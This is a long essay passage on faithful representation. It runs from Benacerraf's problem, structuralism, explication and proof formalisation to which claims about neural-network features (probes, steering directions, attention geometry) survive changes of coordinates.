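Ernie forms each new number as a set containing the previous number and all its members, while Johnny's set contains only the previous number. So 1 is a member of Ernie's 3 but not of Johnny's, whose only member is 2. Ernie's 17 has seventeen members and Johnny's has one. But they agree on all of arithmetic, and both can count sheep by pairing them with the numbers from 1 upwards.

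Benacerraf argues that if 3 is a set, it must be one set in particular, so Ernie and Johnny can't both be right. Both accounts meet every requirement of arithmetic and counting, and they differ only on questions that never arise when we use number words. Benacerraf thinks it borders on the absurd to say that one account is right but that we could never establish which by argument, so he concludes that numbers are not sets.

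Benacerraf also considers whether there is a better choice of sets than both. The philosopher Gottlob Frege took 3 to be the class of all three-membered classes, which looks less arbitrary because it ties the number to what all trios share. But no such class exists in the usual consistent set theories. Benacerraf adds that "seventeen" is used more like "many" or "all" than like the name of a class. Reducing arithmetic to set theory doesn't show that numbers are sets either. The logician Gaisi Takeuti reduced a form of set theory to a theory of ordinal numbers (numbers for positions in a sequence, including infinite ones), so the same reasoning would show that sets are really numbers.

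On Benacerraf's own view, arithmetic describes a pattern that many systems of objects share. Being the number 3 means coming after 1 and 2 and before 4, 5 and the rest, and any object can fill that place in some sequence. But he thinks an endless sequence can serve as the numbers only if we have a general method for calculating which of two entries comes first, because we expect to be able to calculate which of two numbers is greater. Suppose we give each formula of logic a code number, then build a sequence by alternating between the codes of valid formulas and the remaining numbers. We would have no such method for this sequence, because no computer program can decide for every formula whether it is valid.

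Most philosophers accept at least the negative part of this argument. *Breaking the Tie* (2023) disputes its central premise, claiming that there are metaphysically relevant reasons to prefer Ernie's sets, known as the von Neumann ordinals. Set theorists usually choose them because the same construction extends to infinite numbers. That is a reason to use Ernie's sets, but it answers Benacerraf only if it is also a reason to think that people who had never heard of set theory were referring to those sets when they talked about numbers.

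### Structures without particular objects

Structuralists agree with Benacerraf that mathematics is about patterns, but they disagree about what patterns are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Stewart Shapiro holds that the natural-number structure exists independently of any system that has it, and that 3 is a place in this structure and an object in its own right. Geoffrey Hellman avoids such objects by reading "2 + 3 = 5" as the claim that, in every possible system satisfying the axioms of arithmetic, the things that play the roles of 2 and 3 add up to the thing that plays the role of 5. He also has to assume that such a system is possible, since otherwise "2 + 3 = 6" would be true as well. A less ambitious option is to treat Ernie's sets as the numbers for now and accept that Johnny's would have worked equally well.

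This choice is harmless because arithmetic has its own uniqueness theorem. In 1888 Richard Dedekind proved that any two systems that satisfy his axioms match one to one, preserving order, addition and multiplication. Every statement of arithmetic is therefore true in both or false in both. As in measurement, the result depends on the axioms. Dedekind's axioms refer to all collections of numbers. Logicians often use weaker axioms that don't, and these also fit systems with extra, infinitely large numbers.

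One objection to Shapiro's kind of structuralism is that different places in a structure can have the same structural properties. The complex numbers contain two square roots of −1, i and −i. If we swap them everywhere, every true equation stays true. For example, (1 + i)² = 2i becomes (1 − i)² = −2i. So i and −i have exactly the same structural properties. If a mathematical object is nothing more than its structural properties, i and −i should be the same number, but they are different numbers.

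Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism’s identity crisis*, discusses James Ladyman's reply that relations can separate i and −i, since each is the mirror image (complex conjugate) of the other but not of itself. Button accepts this for i and −i but points out that it fails for simpler structures, such as a graph of two points with no line between them. Every relation that one point has to the other, it also has to itself, so Ladyman's test counts them as one point. Button proposes to keep most structures as real objects and to treat only those like this graph as a manner of speaking. A statement about the graph then means that something holds of every system of that form made up of places in a real structure. Unlike Hellman's reading, this doesn't rely on merely possible systems. Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, replies that nothing requires mathematical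 objects to differ in some describable way. He suggests that "i" works like a letter that a mathematician introduces in a proof to stand for one of two roots, without saying which.

The cyclic group of order five raises the same issue. Doubling every element sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3, and preserves all the sums, so nothing in the group singles out the element we called 1. Doubling also turns representation A into representation B, since B gives each element the rotation that A gives its double. A and B are inequivalent only if it matters which element gets which rotation, so they are the same if we want to represent just the pattern of the group.

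The idea that structures give us back a single target faces a more direct problem. Horsten (2025), in *Structures in Arbitrary Object Theory*, uses an argument of Hellman's against Kit Fine's account, on which the natural-number structure is itself a sequence of special abstract objects. Swapping the first two objects gives another endless sequence with a first member, and it satisfies the axioms of arithmetic equally well. It is then unclear why the original should be the real natural-number structure. Benacerraf raised the same kind of question about sets, and here it applies to the places in a structure. Horsten responds by denying that the natural-number structure is itself a sequence, so it has no places to swap. But he admits that his own theory provides many candidates for the structure, none of them privileged.

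None of these objections casts doubt on arithmetic. Ernie and Johnny would still agree that 17 is prime even if every structuralist account of numbers were wrong.

### Making an informal idea exact

Ernie and Johnny at least agree on the axioms that their sets have to satisfy. But mathematicians and scientists often have only a rough idea of what they want to capture. Rudolf Carnap called replacing such an idea with an exact one "explication". One of his examples was the move from "warmer" to a temperature scale. In another, biologists replaced the everyday word "fish", which once covered most animals that live in water, with a narrower concept that excludes whales.

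Carnap gave four requirements for an explication in 1950. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three allow. He thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is correct, because the old concept isn't exact enough, and that we can ask only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is better than another. Benacerraf doesn't object to a philosopher identifying 3 with {{{∅}}} in this way, to show that sets can serve as numbers, but he thinks it would be a mistake to claim to have discovered what 3 was all along.

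A definition that covers every case so far may still fail to cover the next one. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture". He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is still one, because nobody has had to consider such a case. Open texture differs from vagueness, since "cat" may have no doubtful cases now but could have one later. Waismann thought that most empirical concepts were like this, unlike mathematical ones, since a triangle's three sides determine everything about it.

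Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* makes mathematics look much less different. It is a classroom dialogue that follows the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube satisfies the formula, but the students find solids that don't.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
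|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Star solid with 12 five-pointed stars as faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| The same star solid, with 60 triangles as faces | 32 | 90 | 60 | 2 |

Some students protect the formula by denying that the hollow cube or the picture frame is a polyhedron. Others restrict the formula to solids without dents or holes. The teacher prefers to ask which step of the proof fails. The proof involves removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which works for a cube but not for a picture frame. This suggests a new concept, a solid whose surface can be stretched flat in this way, and the proof applies to all such solids. The star solid is harder, because whether it obeys the formula depends on what we count as a face.

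If earlier mathematicians had a definite concept of a polyhedron and simply overlooked some of the solids it covered, such as picture frames, Euler's formula was false from the start. Lakatos's history makes it at least as plausible that their use of the word left open whether a picture frame counted, and that later mathematicians decided it. The decision wasn't arbitrary, because a definition that excluded picture frames would have kept Euler's formula true but hidden a more general one. Topologists later showed that V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a single closed surface with g holes through it. A picture frame has one hole, so the formula gives its value of 0.

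### Squeezing an informal notion

Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that some informal notions, such as logical validity, are determinate before anyone defines them. Informally, an argument is valid if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The usual exact definition covers only interpretations in which the things under discussion form a set. But we can also talk about all sets at once, and they do not form a set. The exact definition therefore leaves out some interpretations, so it might seem to count too many arguments as valid.

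Kreisel showed that it doesn't, at least for first-order logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "not", "all" and "some" applied to individual things. His argument has three steps:

- If we can derive the conclusion from the premises by the standard rules, the argument is informally valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth under every interpretation.
- If the argument is informally valid, no interpretation in a set is a counterexample.
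- If no interpretation in a set is a counterexample, we can derive the conclusion by the standard rules. Kurt Gödel proved this in his completeness theorem.

These steps form a circle, so derivability, informal validity and the exact definition apply to the same arguments. Unlike Carnap, someone who accepts the steps can call the exact definition correct, not just satisfactory.

The logician Peter Smith has objected that the notion in Kreisel's argument is no longer the everyday one. Most people would say that "this is red, so it is coloured" follows logically, but it doesn't if we may reinterpret "red" and "coloured" at will. The argument therefore starts after someone has already sharpened "follows from" into "true under every interpretation". Smith's objection seems right. Kreisel's method can prove that a partly sharpened notion can be made fully precise in only one way, but not that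 this notion was the only thing people could have meant. The method also needs a completeness theorem like Gödel's. Second-order logic, which also generalises about properties of things, has no complete set of rules, so the same argument fails there, and nobody has a similar argument for "polyhedron".

### Do representations help to make their objects?

Kreisel also remarked that what matters in mathematics is the objectivity of its statements, not the existence of its objects. MathObRe, a French and German research project that began in 2014, took this as a starting point. ANR's *Mathematics*, the project's summary for the French agency that funded it, proposes that mathematical objects are as they are because of how we represent them, whereas in physics, if all goes well, we represent objects as we do because of how they are.

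One of the project's examples is the natural numbers as strings of strokes. We stipulate how an abstract number relates to each string, such as ||| or ||||, so that we can identify the number by something we can draw. In the project's terms, mathematical objects are real if they have concrete representations of this kind and ideal if they don't. We choose the system but not its results. Once we define addition as writing one string after another, adding ||| and |||| gives seven strokes, and any other answer is wrong.

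On this view, numbers are not a canonical target, because they depend on how we represent them. According to the summary, constraints on representation might still make mathematics objective, but it's hard to say what those constraints are. For strokes, they come from the physical marks. It's less clear where they come from for objects that nobody can draw, such as an infinite set.

A weaker claim, which is easier to defend, is that mathematicians deal with systems of representations and that what they can prove depends on which representations are available. *Handling mathematical objects* (2013) proposes this after examining Bernhard Riemann's work on complex functions. It takes the approach of a movement, partly indebted to Lakatos, that studies mathematics through the work of actual mathematicians and is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical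 Practice* (2026). Someone who believes that complex functions existed long before Riemann can accept the claim, since a new representation of an object may reveal facts that were already there.

### From a proof to a formal derivation

Proofs in mathematics journals are informal. They mix ordinary language with symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal derivation spells out every step in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check it. Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that an informal proof is correct if a corresponding formal derivation exists. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) ask what "corresponding" means.

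For DeDeo and Duede, a formal derivation faithfully represents an informal proof if it meets two conditions. It must adequately represent the theorem, and it must track the informal proof, which means that each informal step matches one or more formal steps and that the steps depend on one another in the same way. Without the second condition, a derivation would show only that the theorem is provable. Mathematicians who trust a long, clumsy proof of the theorem already know that, but may still want to know whether a short, elegant proof also works.

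A formal proof can fail the requirement of adequate representation even when every step is right. In an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a well-known theorem about prime numbers, a mistake in the definition of "prime" meant that no number satisfied it. The computer accepted the proof because any statement is true of all the members of an empty collection. Mathematicians test definitions on examples, such as by checking that 7 counts as prime, which makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out.

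DeDeo and Duede illustrate tracking with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime. But M is larger than N, a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede reject the step to "M is prime", which does fail as a general rule. If N is 5, then M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides but which equals 11 × 11. A correct derivation would therefore contain nothing that matches this step.

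A more generous reader could defend the proof, though. We are supposing that N is the largest prime, so if M weren't prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than N. But no number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime. A derivation that included this reasoning would match the proof as the generous reader understands it. Whether the derivation corresponds to the proof therefore depends on what we take the written proof to leave unsaid, and two competent readers may differ about that.

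Formalisers break a proof into many small claims that a person can read, which makes it easier to judge whether the formal proof corresponds to the informal one. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a recent proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which contains 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements. Its Lean version has at least 910 declarations, each with a stated claim or definition. Formalisers can also compare the structure of the two proofs, check that someone wrote the derivation by following the informal proof, or see whether each helps to explain the other. Some of this evidence is weaker when an AI system writes the derivation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has produced a valid Lean proof that there is no largest prime, but its steps don't obviously match any that a person would take. The theorem is just as certain, but we can't use the derivation to check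 whether Euclid's argument for it works.

### One correct formalisation or many?

Even a single sentence can have several good translations into Lean, because mathematicians who use different libraries define things differently. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, therefore reject the idea of one canonical translation. They replace it with a probability distribution 𝒟 over all the translations that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate F is ε-faithful if it is provably equivalent to a translation I drawn from this distribution with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

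Pr[F ↔ I is provable] ≥ 1 − ε

The sentence "every natural number is greater than zero" is true if the natural numbers start at 1 and false if they start at 0. Suppose half of the acceptable translations use each convention. A candidate that starts at 1 is then equivalent to only half of the translations, so ε can't be lower than 0.5. This bound reflects a real ambiguity in the sentence, which wouldn't show up if the candidate were compared with a single official translation.

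But provable equivalence is too weak a test for statements that are true. Mohammad and Sheikh discuss the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact, non-empty set K of real numbers reaches a maximum. (A compact set is bounded and includes its end points.) A good translation says that there is some x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. A bad one reverses the order and says that for every y in K there is some x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivial, since we can choose x to be y, and Mohammad and Sheikh rightly call it unfaithful. Yet both statements are provable, and any two provable statements can be proved equivalent, so the trivial statement is faithful by their own definition.

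The method applies the definition indirectly, using Lean to check which of a set of test statements follow from the candidate translation and which imply it, then comparing the results with what the original sentence should give. On a collection of 2,183 sentences paired with translations, it caught 89.6% of the bad translations and wrongly rejected 3% of the good ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the bad ones. But with unlimited time, Lean could prove that any provable statement follows from any other, so no test statement could separate the good translation of the extreme value theorem from the trivial one. The method probably catches such cases only because each query is limited to 30 seconds. With that limit, it comes closer to measuring whether one statement *easily* leads to another, which may be a better guide to meaning than provable equivalence but isn't what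 the definition describes.

Mohammad and Sheikh return to a canonical standard in another example. The statement to be translated is that a group homomorphism (a map that respects the rule for combining elements) sends distinct elements to distinct elements if only the identity goes to the identity. This is the shortcut for checking that a group representation is faithful. The candidate translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements needn't have inverses. The candidate passed their main test, and they treat the difference as one of convention. They detect the difference with a second test, which compares the candidate with a prediction of the one canonical form the translation should take.

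But this is more than a matter of convention, because the shortcut relies on inverses. For example, a map from the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on under addition can send 0 to "off" and every other number to "on", where combining two settings gives "on" unless both are "off". This map respects the rule for combining, and only 0 goes to "off", but 1 and 2 both go to "on". The translated statement is therefore false if the elements being mapped form only a monoid. Allowing many acceptable translations was reasonable, but it was still necessary to say which differences between them are harmless.

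### What has to be fixed in advance

A group representation can't be faithful or unfaithful until we have specified the group, because the definition refers to the group's elements. In that sense it needs a target, but the same target can have several equally faithful representations, such as rotation by 72 degrees and rotation by 144 degrees. The target can also depend on a person's purpose, which may require a temperature scale to match comparisons of temperature gaps, as Celsius does, or the ratios that matter for heat engines, which Celsius does not. Once the target is chosen, the theorems determine which scales work, and "twice as hot" has no meaning in Celsius whatever the purpose.

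Arithmetic doesn't need particular objects as its target. Ernie's and Johnny's sets are both faithful to the pattern that the axioms describe, and Dedekind's theorem guarantees that every arithmetical statement has the same truth value in both. If *Breaking the Tie* is right, the numbers may be Ernie's sets, but Johnny's arithmetic would be just as accurate. Arithmetic does need agreement on which relations count, because the boys agree about sums but disagree about which numbers are members of which.

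Not even that much was settled for "polyhedron" when Euler stated his formula. Kreisel's argument shows that an informal notion can sometimes have only one exact version, but mathematicians don't need such a proof to reject a definition. A few firm cases are often enough. Everyone agreed that a cube is a polyhedron and that 7 is prime, so a definition of "prime" that no number satisfies was wrong, whether or not a single correct definition already existed.

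## Which claims about features survive a change of coordinates?

Suppose we double one number in a network's activations, halve another, and adjust the weights applied to them to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but the lengths of its activations and the angles between them change. A claim that two features are at right angles could therefore become false.

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete unless it specifies which changes of coordinates don't matter. Similarly, "twice as hot" isn't meaningful for temperatures in Celsius, because the ratio changes when they are converted to Fahrenheit. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, because people who say that a concept is a direction often disagree, without noticing, about which changes matter.

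### The four parts of a claim

On this proposal, a complete claim about a representation has four parts:

- G, the equivalence group, contains the changes of coordinates that only alter the description.
- M is the space where the object of the claim lives, such as the space of probes, with a rule for how each change in G affects such an object.
- F is the procedure that produces the object from the network's activations.
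- P is the property that the researcher asserts of the object.

Let φ be the network's activations, m any object in M, and g any change in G. The claim has to meet two conditions:

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m)

The equation for F requires the same result whether we change coordinates and then run the procedure or run the procedure and then change the coordinates of its output. The equation for P requires that changing coordinates never affects whether the object has the property.

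For example, suppose the average activation is (3, 2) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. The difference in means is (1, 1). Let A = diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first number of every activation and halves the second. The averages become (6, 1) and (4, 0.5), and their difference is (2, 0.5). Applying A to (1, 1) gives the same answer, so the difference in means transforms in the same way as the activations.

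Principal component analysis fails this test. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the method picks the second axis as the direction of greatest variation. After the change, the variances are 4 and 1, and it picks the first. But A maps each axis to itself, so the method has picked a different direction, not the same one in new coordinates.

Claims about properties can also fail to survive A. For example, the length of the displacement changes from 1.41 to 2.06. But a claim that the displacement for statements about cities is parallel to the one for statements about translation does survive, because A keeps parallel displacements parallel.

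### Probes and steering directions

Researchers usually steer a network by adding a displacement to its activations. A displacement and a linear probe's weights are both lists of d numbers, so people often compare them by cosine similarity or use the weights as a steering direction.

Applying A again changes the displacement v = (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). The probe w = (1, 1) has to change in the opposite way, to (0.5, 2), so that every text keeps the same score. Its first weight halves because the number it multiplies has doubled, and its second weight doubles because the number it multiplies has halved.

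| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement v | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Readout wᵀv | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cosine | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 2 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 0.47 |

Under a change of coordinates A, a feature direction v becomes Av and a probe's weight vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w. The readout, which is how much adding v raises the probe's score, therefore stays the same, but the cosine between v and w can change. In the example, the readout stays at 2 while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.47.

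Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into matching displacements works in all coordinates, except the rule that always returns zero. In two dimensions, for example, the probe (1, 0) reads only the first number, so it stays the same if we stretch the second axis or add a multiple of the first number to the second. A matching displacement would have to stay the same too. But stretching the second axis changes any displacement whose second number isn't zero, and adding multiples of the first number to the second changes any displacement whose first number isn't zero, so the only possible match is (0, 0).

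A probe and a steering vector are therefore different kinds of object unless we choose an inner product, which is a rule for calculating lengths and angles. This choice restricts which coordinate changes we ignore. If we ignore only rotations, reflections and shifts, probes and steering vectors change in the same way. If we also ignore uniform rescaling, only their directions correspond, because doubling every activation doubles a steering vector but halves the probe weights needed to give the same output.

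A concept's direction and the probe that detects it can also differ within a single set of coordinates. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) scores 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", but its cosine with the "cat" direction is only 0.8 because it has to tilt away from "cat" to avoid responding to "happy".

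### The floor set by the architecture

Sometimes the network's structure determines which changes of coordinates we should ignore. An attention head computes how much one position in a text draws on another by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The result depends only on their product qᵀk, so it stays the same if we change every key and make a change to every query that cancels it out.

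Take the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and the query (3, 1). The query's scores with them are 4 and 2. If we apply A to the keys, they become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.88. The query becomes (1.5, 2), and its scores are still 4 and 2, so the head does the same thing even though its keys are no longer at right angles.

Yao and colleagues therefore also require G to include every change the architecture allows at the place where the researcher takes the activations. A claim that fails under such a change isn't about the function the network computes. The place matters because changing the queries and keys has no effect on the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there.

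Many language models also rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the position in the text. This method, rotary position embedding, allows fewer changes of coordinates, but we can still rescale each pair by a different amount. If we replace each number in the example with a pair, the keys' cosine still goes from 0 to 0.88. Even rescaling a whole head can mislead researchers who rank heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this rescaling can change the ranking.

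KeyDiff, for example, saves memory by discarding keys that have high cosine similarity to others. It could discard different keys in two copies of a model that compute the same function, though it may work well on existing models. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring instead how much an attention score changes, on average, when one key replaces another. For the query above, the score changes by 2 in either set of coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) characterises heads by the product of their query and key weights, which stays the same under these changes of coordinates.

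### Which quantities survive

Yao and colleagues audited common measurements to find the largest group of changes that each one survives.

| Group | Changes it contains | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible linear change, plus a shift | How many dimensions activations span, whether one subspace contains another, whether displacements are parallel |
| Similarity | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling | Cosines, right angles, nearest neighbours, leading principal directions |
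| Isometry | Rotation, reflection and shift | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering push, an SAE's reconstruction error |
| Signed permutation | Reordering latents and flipping their signs | The sparsity penalty on an SAE's latents |

Affine claims are the strongest in the table because they survive the most changes, and some of them hold across different networks. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict the same next-word probabilities as each other. It proves that, under certain conditions, some linear properties hold in all such models or in none. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The conditions matter because two models can differ in parts of their activations that have no effect on the prediction, so displacements that are parallel in one model may not be parallel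 in the other.

Similarity transformations (rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts) preserve cosines between directions, but stretching one axis can change them. A shift can also change cosines between raw activations, unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation.

SAEs appear in two rows because they involve two spaces, one for activations and one for latents. In activation space, reconstruction error depends on lengths. The errors (1, 0) and (0, 1) start out the same size, but applying A makes their squared errors 4 and 0.25, so training could favour different latents. In latent space, mixing the latents and adjusting their directions to compensate can leave the reconstruction unchanged, but generally changes the sparsity penalty.

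The most restrictive step in an analysis usually limits its conclusion. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether language models refuse requests. They tested a difference-in-means vector by adding it to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and by removing it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they don't support exactly the same claim.

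### A direction for truthfulness

The choice between a probe and a displacement can matter in practice. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each attention head's output, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and pushed those heads' outputs along a direction for truth while the model wrote its answers. The table gives the product of the model's truthfulness and informativeness scores, using the best strength of push for each direction.

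| Direction of the push | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The difference in means is already a displacement, but turning probe weights into one requires a geometry. Li and colleagues partly supplied that geometry by scaling each push to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction, so doubling every activation would double the push. Yao and colleagues conclude that the procedure works under coordinate changes in the similarity group, although it still relies on the usual definition of right angles.

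That may not be enough at this point in the network. A later matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so we can change the coordinates of the output and adjust that matrix to undo the change. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that any invertible linear change can be undone this way, at least for the attention mechanism on its own. Two copies of LLaMA could therefore give identical answers before the intervention but respond differently when we shift the head outputs along their probe weights. The difference in means would point in corresponding directions in both copies, although the size of the shift could differ.

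This might help explain why the difference in means worked better, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the best push along that direction was also stronger and changed the model's ordinary predictions more.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a similar gap in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They trained truth probes on statements about cities, then used them to make models treat false statements about Spanish words as true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the weights of a standard linear probe had an effect of 0.13, compared with 0.77 for the difference in means, although both classified statements about equally accurately. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were 0.55 and 0.58, so the choice doesn't always matter much. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*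 (2023) also reports that the difference in means had more causal influence than the other directions tested.

Marks and Tegmark also turn the displacement, which is the difference in means, into a probe by multiplying it by Σ⁻¹, where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary among true statements and among false ones. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix in the original example, so the displacement (1, 1) gives the probe (1, 1). After we apply A, Σ becomes diag(4, 1/4), and Σ⁻¹ turns the new displacement (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2), which is how the probe should change. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the rule uses the data as well as the displacement, but it makes the geometry depend on which statements the researcher collected.

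### An inner product from concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a geometry based on the concepts themselves. A language model gives each possible next word y a vector γ(y) and each context x a final activation λ(x), and the probability of y given x is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). If we apply any invertible matrix A to the word vectors and A⁻ᵀ to the activations, every probability stays the same. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it can't determine a single correct inner product.

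They therefore added the principle that causally separable concepts should be at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both. A concept's direction among word vectors works as a probe, and an inner product that follows this principle also turns that direction into the displacement that steers the model towards the concept.

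To estimate one, they assumed that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen word tells us little about the value of a separable concept. This led them to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) describes how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary. If we change coordinates, the covariance changes too, in a way that leaves the result the same. The principle doesn't pick out a unique inner product, however. In d dimensions it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them.

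The formula was tested on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. For all but one, word pairs that expressed the same concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male and female, differed in roughly the same direction. The directions for most concepts were nearly at right angles to each other, except for related concepts such as verb forms. Adding the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and hardly changed the relative probability of "King" and "king".

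### Would the right angles appear anyway?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such right angles show little about what a model has learned. They mainly criticize *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extended the approach to categories such as animals. The formula amounts to choosing coordinates in which word vectors vary equally in every direction, which tends to push the vectors towards right angles. Even random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions.

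They repeated the 2025 analysis with words for emotions and found that joy was nearly at right angles to sadness, although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of unrelated objects gave similar results, and so did word vectors from an untrained model.

This is a strong objection to treating right angles as evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still interprets near-zero values this way. The objection also weakens part of the steering result. Adding the male-to-female displacement changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two directions. If that product is close to zero for almost any two concepts, the change in log-odds will be close to zero for almost any two concepts as well.

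The objection is weaker against the finding that "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as other male and female pairs. Park and colleagues compared each pair with a direction estimated from the other pairs, and random pairs of words aligned with that direction much less well. The finding also holds up better under changes of coordinates, because parallel displacements stay parallel.

The approach doesn't readily extend to truthfulness. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that no pairs of words differ only in truthfulness the way "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

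Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, base the geometry on the model's predictions instead. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "basic type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, first converts the activation into the average of all the word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. This average changes with the coordinates in the same way as a probe, so adding the probe's weights to it makes sense. Dual steering then finds the activation that would produce the new average.

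With a perfect probe, dual steering reaches the desired level of a concept while changing the model's predictions as little as possible, by one standard measure. In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image model, it preserved unrelated predictions better than ordinary steering. Ordinary steering from "cat" to "dog" temporarily made a picture of both animals the image model's top choice, while dual steering moved directly to pictures of dogs. The practical version adds a small correction that does depend on the coordinates. The tests covered only the layer that produces the output.

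### Is the choice of group arbitrary?

Training produces one particular set of weights, in which the angles between keys are definite. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that a claim about those angles describes these weights and how training produced them, not the function they compute. To generalise the claim, researchers would have to show that the same angles recur across seeds and training runs.

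*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that ordinary angles in LLaMA-2 partly track meaning, even though the training objective doesn't single them out. Training may therefore favour some coordinates in practice. Someone monitoring a single model may need only facts about its actual weights, but a monitor that relied on the angles between keys could stop working after a change that had no effect on the model's behaviour.

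A more serious worry is that researchers could choose a group to suit their claim. Anyone who wants to report a length can declare a group that contains only isometries. Yao and colleagues admit that a researcher can always meet the two conditions by shrinking the group, so they judge a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. Readers can work out that largest group whatever group the researcher declared.

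The architecture also limits the choice, but only where it allows a change of coordinates. According to *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026), normalisation layers and other practical details leave real transformers with fewer such changes than idealised ones. Where the architecture settles little, the choice still depends partly on the researcher's purpose. That seems acceptable if the researcher states the purpose, since comparing directions requires angles and calibrating a steering intervention requires lengths.

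We can tell whether two claims concern the same thing once the group and the space are stated. If one laboratory reports a truth probe and another a truth displacement, a low cosine between them doesn't show that the laboratories disagree, because they first need a way to convert one into the other. None of this requires a privileged set of coordinates, so a claim can be faithful to the model without one.

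The transformations in the table cannot show whether the laboratories have found a representation of truth, because a direction that tracks truth and one that tracks what well-informed writers would assert change in the same way under all of them. Both laboratories could have found the same direction and described it correctly in every set of coordinates, but mislabeled it.

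## Can a scientific model be faithful without a target?

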